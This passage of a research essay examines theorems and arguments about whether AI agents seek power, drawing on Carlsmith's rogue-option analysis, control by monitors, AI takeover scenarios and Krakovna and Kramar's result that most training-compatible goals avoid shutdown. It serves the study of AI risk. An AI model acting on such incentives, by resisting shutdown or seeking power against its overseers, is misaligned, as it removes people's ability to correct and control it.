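How much an agent gives up to keep its options open depends on how other agents react. Tarsney notes that power, as he defines it, need not come at anyone's expense. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want mushrooms and green peppers, and who would all go along with anyone's suggestion. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza. But when people want different things and won't give way, one person can be sure of getting her way only if the others can't stop her. This gives them a reason to resist.

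A Markov decision process has only one agent, so it can represent resistance only as part of the building. Suppose a guard in the right corridor catches the agent with probability p. If the guard sends it to room A, the risk gives it no reason to go left, because going left leads to room A anyway. If the guard locks it in a cell that is worth 0 under every goal, then with uniform rewards, going right is optimal for a share of 3/4 × (1 − p) of goals. Going right is therefore no longer optimal for most goals once p reaches 1/3, or 4/9 if there are nine rooms on the right. The model holds p fixed, but real guards may try harder as the agent becomes more capable.

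Carlsmith has the most detailed account of how such costs combine. He objects that people often go straight from saying that power is useful for most goals to saying that an AI system would seek it. He proposes to compare the system's best "rogue" option, in which it seeks power its designers didn't intend it to have, with its best option that isn't rogue. Besides the chance of success, the comparison depends on four things:

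- how satisfied the system is with its best alternative to going rogue,
- how much it wants the power it would have if it succeeded,
- how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way,
- how bad it would find a failed attempt.

His example is an employee who thinks she has an even chance of stealing $10 million from her company by hacking its payment system. If she succeeds, she will have to live abroad under a false name.

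Suppose success is worth 1 to her, getting caught is worth 0, and she would give up 0.1 to avoid the lying and stealing. With a 50 per cent chance of success, the attempt is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. If keeping her job is worth 0.6, she stays honest unless her chance of success is above 70 per cent. If she hates her job and it is worth only 0.3, she should try. She should also try if her job is worth 0.6 but a failed hack would go unnoticed, because she would still have the job, and the attempt would be worth 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.6) − 0.1 = 0.7.

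Counting goals can't settle a case like this, because she likes money just as much throughout. Carlsmith concludes from it that designers can make power-seeking less attractive by changing what an AI system wants, which he calls motivation control, or by changing its options, which he calls option control. Societies prevent crime in both ways, by teaching children that it is wrong and by making it unlikely to succeed. A designer who can't remove an AI system's desire for power might still be able to improve its alternatives or make its attempts to gain power more likely to fail.

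### How much power would an agent seek?

Thorstad argues that even if power would help most agents, it doesn't follow that they would pursue it, let alone until humanity had permanently lost control. His example is money, which would help with many of his goals. He still wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Most people want to earn a living, but few would rob a bank and hardly anyone seeks to rule the world.

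The tenant who stops at nine rooms is a simpler example of this point. She values every extra room and would take as many as she could get if they were free, but a rent of 1 per cent of the gap between her worst and best rewards is enough to make her stop. We can't predict where she will stop from a theorem that shows only that more options are better.

An agent might not stop if its gains didn't diminish. Thorstad considers two kinds of agent whose goals are bad enough to support the worry. One gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people. The other cares so much about some goal that enough progress on it would outweigh the harm. In the model with uniform rewards, the gain from extra rooms is at most 1 per step, so a high enough cost always stops the agent. But if an agent values each paperclip as much as the last, its gain grows in proportion to its resources, and any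 fixed cost eventually becomes too small to stop it. Thorstad replies that nobody has shown that training produces such goals, and that examples of training gone wrong involve much milder mistakes.

### Costs for a very capable agent

The best defence of the theorems is that these costs would be small for an agent capable enough to be dangerous. Carlsmith thinks the classic argument for AI risk relies on this, because it assumes a superintelligent system that could take over the world very easily and by many routes. Such a system would almost certainly succeed, so it needn't worry about failure, and it could avoid most of what it dislikes doing by choosing another route. The only remaining question is whether it would value ruling the world even slightly more than its best alternative. The equivalent for the employee would be a 99.9 per cent chance of success and a way to get the money without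 lying or stealing.

Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent system would have this kind of advantage if AI progress were very fast, but he doesn't think it obvious. Many slightly weaker AI systems would already exist by then. Some might have improved computer security or be monitoring the new system, and competitors' systems would be catching up. He is less hopeful about the monitors themselves. People could lose control even if no single system had an overwhelming advantage, either because several systems could take control by working together or because each stopped following instructions independently.

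The reply is also incomplete because greater ability can shrink the gain from extra options as well as the reward an agent gives up to get them. In the model with uniform rewards, going from a choice of 1,000 rooms to a choice of 2,000 raises an agent's reward by only about 0.0005 per step. Greater ability makes the agent more likely to take the extra rooms only if the reward it gives up for them falls faster than that gain. For the paperclip maker the gain doesn't shrink, so power that took little to acquire would be as dangerous as the classic argument assumes.

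## Do agents that reason imperfectly still gain from more options?

POWER and the economists' value of a menu both assume that an agent always chooses the best available option. Real agents have limited time, knowledge and computation, so they overlook some options and misjudge others. Such agents, called bounded agents, often gain less from a longer menu than the formulas imply, and sometimes a longer menu makes them worse off.

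### Options the agent can't find

POWER can be misleading because it is calculated as if the agent follows the best possible policy, whether or not the agent could discover it. Anyone could buy the ticket that will win next week's lottery, but Turner and colleagues point out that it seems wrong to say that a person in the shop has the power to win.

In an appendix, "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines a version of POWER for bounded agents. This version averages the reward an agent would earn across goals, using the policy it would actually follow for each goal.

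In one example, an agent has a number of possible actions equal to 1 followed by ten billion zeros. From the start, half of these actions lead to a left-hand area and half to a right-hand area. On the left, half of the actions lead to end state 1 and half to end state 2. On the right, one action leads to end state 3, another to end state 4, and all the others to end state 5. An agent that tries actions at random soon learns how to reach 1, 2 and 5, but it will almost certainly never find 3 or 4.

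The table gives this version of POWER for three agents, assuming independent uniform rewards and γ = 1.

| What the agent knows | At the start | On the left | On the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it acts at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| How to reach 1, 2 and 5 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| How to reach all five | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

The agent that knows three end states has more power on the left, where it can choose between two of them. Ordinary POWER is higher on the right, because an agent that knows everything can choose among three end states there. Counting the end states on each side would therefore wrongly predict that the partly informed agent will go right.

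The example also shows that an agent can gain power by learning. If the partly informed agent is on the right and discovers the two rare actions, its power there rises from 1/2 to 3/4 even though the environment hasn't changed, a gain that ordinary POWER can't measure.

An agent can also know about every option and still choose badly. Suppose an agent wants only room B, which is worth 1 to it, and is ten times as likely to pick any given room worth 1 as any given room worth 0. If B is the only room, it gets 1. If it can choose from B, C and D, it picks B ten times in twelve. If it can choose from B and 99 rooms it doesn't want, it picks B only about 9 per cent of the time, so it would do better if the other 99 were locked. Kreps's first condition, that a menu is at least as good as any menu contained in it, fails here because the agent sometimes chooses an option it doesn't want.

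An agent that reasons imperfectly can still gain from extra rooms if they are about as likely to suit it as the ones it has. With uniform rewards and the same tendency to make mistakes, its average reward rises from 0.5 with one room towards about 0.68 as the number of rooms grows. An agent that never made mistakes would approach an average of 1.

### Options that take effort to examine

A person can often decide how carefully to study a menu. Ergin and Sarver (2009), in *A Subjective Model of Temporal Preferences*, discuss a model of costly contemplation, in which thinking helps people discover what they want but has a cost. We can write the value of a menu in this model as

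V(A) = max over μ of [Σₛ μ(s) × max U(b, s) − c(μ)],

where the inner maximum is over the options b in the menu A. Each μ is a way of thinking about the choice. It determines which taste states the person may find herself in and how much weight each one has, and c(μ) is what that way of thinking costs her.

Suppose the diner values steak at 3 and chicken at 1 in one mood, and steak at 1 and chicken at 2 in the other. The two moods are equally likely, and she doesn't know which she is in unless she stops to think. Without thinking, she orders steak, which is worth 2 on average. If she thinks, she orders the right dish each time and gets 2.5 on average, minus the effort of thinking.

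If thinking lowers her utility by 0.2, the menu {steak, chicken} is worth 2.3 to her, compared with 2 for {steak}. If thinking would lower it by 0.8, she chooses without thinking, and both menus are worth 2. Adding chicken never makes the menu worse because she can ignore it. This is a case of Ergin and Sarver's general result that, when every weight is positive, extra options can't lower the value of a menu, even though thinking lowers utility.

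Because thinking takes effort, she also cares when she gets information. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether the restaurant serves {steak, chicken} or only {steak}, and thinking lowers her utility by 0.2. If she learns the result first, she thinks only when there is a choice to make, and her expected utility is ½ × 2.3 + ½ × 2 = 2.15. If she has to decide what she would order before the toss, thinking gives her ½ × 2.5 + ½ × 2 − 0.2 = 2.05. She would rather know early, because then she never thinks about a choice she won't get to make. Dekel and colleagues' independence condition rules out this preference, so their simple sum over taste states can't describe her.

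The gain from more options depends partly on whether the agent can stop examining them when it likes. Suppose an agent has to look at a room before it can take it, and each look reduces its payoff by 0.02. The rewards of the rooms are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. If the best reward so far is z, another look finds a better room with probability 1 − z, and that room improves the reward by (1 − z)/2 on average. The expected gain from another look is therefore (1 − z)²/2, which equals 0.02 when z = 0.8. So the agent should take the first room with a reward of at least 0.8, or the best room if none is that good.

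| Rooms available | Average reward with free looks | After costs, if it can stop early | After costs, if it must look at every room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.80 | −0.02 |

An agent that can stop early never loses from having more rooms, but it gains almost nothing beyond about ten. An agent that must look at every room does best with six, and with 50 it would be better off staying outside. The last two columns suggest that the effort of analysing a long menu is a reason to prefer a short one only if the agent must analyse all of it.

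### Options that do harm without being chosen

An option can also lower the value of a menu when the person knows exactly what is on the menu and never picks that option. Dekel and colleagues represent this with negatively weighted taste states, as in the example of the dieter and the cake. Ergin and Sarver's general model also allows negative weights, and they conjecture that temptation and regret could explain what those weights mean, citing Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer's work on temptation and Sarver's earlier work on regret.

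The calculation can include the effort of resisting temptation. Suppose salad is worth 3 to the dieter, cake is worth 0, and resisting cake takes effort that lowers the value of her meal by t. She gets 3 − t if she orders salad and 0 if she gives in, so the menu {salad, cake} is worth 3 − t if t is less than 3, and 0 otherwise. With t = 1 she eats salad, but she would be better off by 1 if cake were taken off the menu. With t = 4 she eats cake, and the menu is worth no more to her than one with only cake.

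For a diner who feels regret, whether an extra option helps can depend on when she learns her mood. Suppose the diner with two moods must order before she knows her mood, and finds out afterwards. She orders steak, which is worth 2 on average, and half the time discovers that chicken would have been better by 1. If each unit of missed enjoyment causes her K units of regret, the menu {steak, chicken} is worth 2 − K/2, while {steak} is worth 2 because she has nothing to regret. If she could learn her mood before ordering, adding chicken would instead raise the menu's value by 0.5.

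The power-seeking theorems leave out these effects because an agent in a Markov decision process gets reward only from the states it visits. A designer could imitate temptation by giving a lower reward to any state where cake is available. But relabelling would move that penalty to other states, as it moved the rent on the rooms in the right corridor, so the count of relabelled goals would not reflect it.

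This shows that the value of having more options depends on how an agent chooses as well as on what it wants, though it doesn't show that an artificial agent would feel temptation or regret. An agent that expects its future self to choose badly has a reason to close off options, whatever its goal.

### Going where the options are without gaining from them

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli show that agents can tend towards larger sets of options even if they are poor at choosing. They treat an agent as a rule that turns a parameter, usually a goal, into a probability of choosing each outcome.

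A rule is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if relabelling the goal can redirect it. In the hall, whenever a goal sends a reward maximizer left, swapping the values of A and B sends it right instead, so the maximizer's rule is retargetable from left to right.

Swapping A with C or with D works too, so the relabelled goals that favour the right corridor outnumber those that favour the left by at least three to one. In general, if n such swaps exist, the goals that favour the larger set outnumber those that favour the smaller by at least n to 1. This answers a question that Turner and colleagues had left open, whether more swaps guarantee a stronger tendency.

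The proof doesn't require the agent to pursue its goal well. It covers any decision rule that depends only on how much each option is worth, as long as the larger set contains copies of the smaller one and swapping the smaller set with a copy leaves the full set of options unchanged. Turner and Tadepalli apply it to agents that choose the worst option, agents that choose at random but favour better options, and quantilizers, which pick at random from the top fraction of their options.

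The next table compares four rules in the hall, where A is on the left and the other rooms are on the right. The rewards are independent and uniform, and the agent chooses a room before it sets out. The agent goes right with the same probability under all four rules.

| How the agent chooses a room | Average reward, 3 rooms on the right | Average reward, 999 rooms on the right |
|---|---|---|
| The best | 0.80 | 0.999 |
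| The best of three that it thinks of at random | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| At random | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The worst | 0.20 | 0.001 |

With three rooms on the right, each of these agents goes right 75 per cent of the time, and with 999 rooms, 99.9 per cent of the time. The maximizer gains from the extra rooms. The two agents in the middle rows gain nothing from them, and the one that picks the worst room loses nearly everything. So an agent's tendency to head for more options doesn't show that the options help it. Economists who study menus, by contrast, use what people are willing to pay for a longer menu to infer what they expect to gain from it.

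A satisficer accepts any option that is good enough. Turner and Tadepalli's version picks at random from all the options above a threshold. Suppose the four rooms in the hall have different values, and the threshold is set so that the satisficer accepts only the best room, the best two, the best three or all four. The table shows what it does across the 24 ways of assigning the values to the rooms.

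| Rooms that are good enough | Right more likely | Equally likely | Left more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

In every row, the chance of going right averages 75 per cent. Lowering the agent's standards makes its behaviour less predictable for any particular goal, but doesn't make it more likely to take the left corridor overall.

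Turner and Tadepalli's example has three outcomes in the game Pac-Man: dying, getting a cherry and getting an apple. They say their satisficer strictly favours survival in two thirds of the possible assignments of values. According to their own figures, it does so in only one third, and survival and death tie in the rest. The theorem is unaffected, since the satisficer never favours death.

The result for satisficers depends heavily on the agent choosing at random from everything that is good enough. The agent that loses 0.02 for each look at a room is also a satisficer, with a threshold of 0.8, but it takes the first good room it finds. If it looks at room A first, it stays there for at least 20 per cent of goals, however many rooms there are on the right. With 999 rooms on the right, a maximizer would choose A for only 0.1 per cent of goals. Because the searching agent's choice also depends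 on the order in which it looks, swapping the values of A and B doesn't redirect it if both are above 0.8, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

The agent must also choose between final outcomes. An agent that chooses its corridor by tossing a coin turns right half the time, but an agent that picks a room at random and walks to it turns right three quarters of the time. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between turning a steering wheel at random and driving to a random destination.

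They make the same point with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player starts at the top of a ladder and has five possible moves. Suppose every move except climbing down leads to death. An agent that chooses by the immediate reward of each move will tend to pick one of the other four and die. An agent that chooses between the places it could eventually reach will tend to climb down, because it can reach far more places by staying alive. Only an agent that can plan ahead, or has learned the way, shows the tendency to keep its options open that worries safety researchers.

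### Goals that come from training

In reinforcement learning, designers choose a reward function, and training adjusts a neural network to make behaviour that earned reward more likely. The power-seeking theorems are based on counting reward functions, so their relevance to trained agents depends on how the designers' reward function relates to the trained network's behaviour.

In his May 2022 dissertation, Turner predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI system an incentive to take over the world. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* is more cautious, with a footnote saying that reward changes how a network generalizes but doesn't ensure that the network will optimize reward in situations outside its training. Turner has since called the focus on optimal policies misleading for thinking about AI alignment, and he considers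 the retargetability results more likely to apply to realistic training.

Suppose designers reward an agent for reaching room B, and it learns to turn right and take the first door. If they then put it in a mirror image of the building, it will turn right again and reach the wrong room. Because this agent doesn't compare rooms, we can't predict where it will go by counting the rooms that each corridor leads to.

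Turner and Tadepalli ask whether the training process is retargetable, meaning that changing the rewards changes the trained agent's behaviour to match. That depends on how well the process explores. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning method, never learned to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so no rewards for places outside that room could get it to leave. Go-Explore, a later method, remembers how to get back to places it has found, and Turner and Tadepalli expect it to be much easier to redirect.

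If an agent in the hall must make ten correct moves in a row to reach the rooms on the right, choosing between two moves each time, random exploration succeeds on average once in 1,024 attempts. After 100 attempts, the agent has a 9 per cent chance of having found the rooms, and after 10,000 it has almost certainly found them. The agent trained for only 100 attempts would stay on the left under nearly every reward function. If the training were longer and nothing else changed, the same theorem would begin to predict a tendency to go right.

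Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods will become more retargetable as they improve, because a useful method can teach many different tasks. They infer that sufficiently advanced training would produce agents that tend to seek power for most reward functions. They list cases that their results don't cover, including agents that already share human interests and agents whose behaviour designers can redirect only from one immediate action to another.

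Designers do not choose reward functions at random, and training rules out many goals. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) ask how much of the theorems' conclusion still holds under these conditions. They define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal, and assume that training gives the agent a goal picked at random from this set.

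Suppose the agent later reaches a place unlike any it saw in training, where it can shut down or go on to one of several rooms. Training never involved these rooms or the shutdown state, so any values for them fit the training equally well. If the agent's goal makes shutting down optimal, we can swap the value of shutdown with the value of one of the rooms. The new goal still fits the training but makes the agent avoid shutdown. With n suitable rooms, at least n goals that fit the training avoid shutdown for each one that accepts it. With nine such rooms, at least 90 per cent of the goals that fit the training would avoid shutdown, setting aside those for which shutting down and going on are equally good.

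In this proof, a room is suitable if the agent can collect the room's reward more than once after discounting. At γ = 0.9, a room where the agent can stay is suitable if it takes 22 steps to reach, which gives about 1.09 discounted visits, but not if it takes 23, which gives about 0.98. As γ approaches 1, rooms farther away also become suitable, so the guaranteed share rises.

Krakovna and Kramar's proof gives the agent the reward for shutdown only once, whereas Turner and colleagues treat shutdown as a state in which the agent stays and collects the same reward forever. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that no reward is negative, and these two assumptions together make a large difference. If every reward is between 0 and 1, the agent can keep collecting reward by staying on. If we subtract 2 from every reward, the agent loses at least 1 at each further step. At γ = 0.9, its discounted total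 from staying on forever is then at most −10, while shutting down gives it at least −2, so it prefers shutdown whatever its goal. In Turner and colleagues' model, subtracting 2 from every reward would not change the agent's preferences.

The assumption of a random pick is harder to defend. Krakovna and Kramar give the example of CoinRun, a video game in which an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit the training. So does "reach the end, except in this new level, where the third platform is best", and a random pick from all the goals that fit would nearly always produce one with this kind of exception. The agent instead learned a simple goal that it applied everywhere.

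Training on shutdown would also weaken the result. The proof requires the shutdown state to be new to the agent, because the training behaviour must stay optimal when the values of shutdown and a room are swapped. If designers had often rewarded the agent for shutting down when asked, the swap could contradict what it learned. Krakovna and Kramar list most of these simplifications themselves and call for work that relaxes them. They prove a result about goals and did not train or test any agents.

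Tarsney objects to theorems that assume a lot about an agent's goals, and his objection applies equally whether the reward function is drawn at random from the training-compatible set or from all reward functions. But his own theorems cover only agents that maximize expected utility, so they don't show what a poorly informed or inconsistent agent would do.

Researchers can use menu choices to study trained agents without first deciding what the agents' reward functions are. Suppose an experimenter offers an agent two versions of a coding job. One provides only the tool the job requires and is worth 100 points, and the other adds five spare tools and is worth 99. The experimenter first checks that the agent prefers 100 points to 99 when nothing else differs. The agent then chooses a version, either after reading its full instructions or before it knows what the job will be.

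In the second case, an agent with an unsettled goal has a reason to give up the point, because it might need one of the tools. If it also gives up the point after reading instructions that call for only one tool, it does so for options it has no use for. Based on Ahn and Sarver's conditions, one could also record how often the agent later uses the tools it gave up points for. An agent that keeps giving up points for tools it never uses either misjudges its needs or wants the options for their own sake, and the reward-maximizing agents in Turner and colleagues' theorems would do neither.
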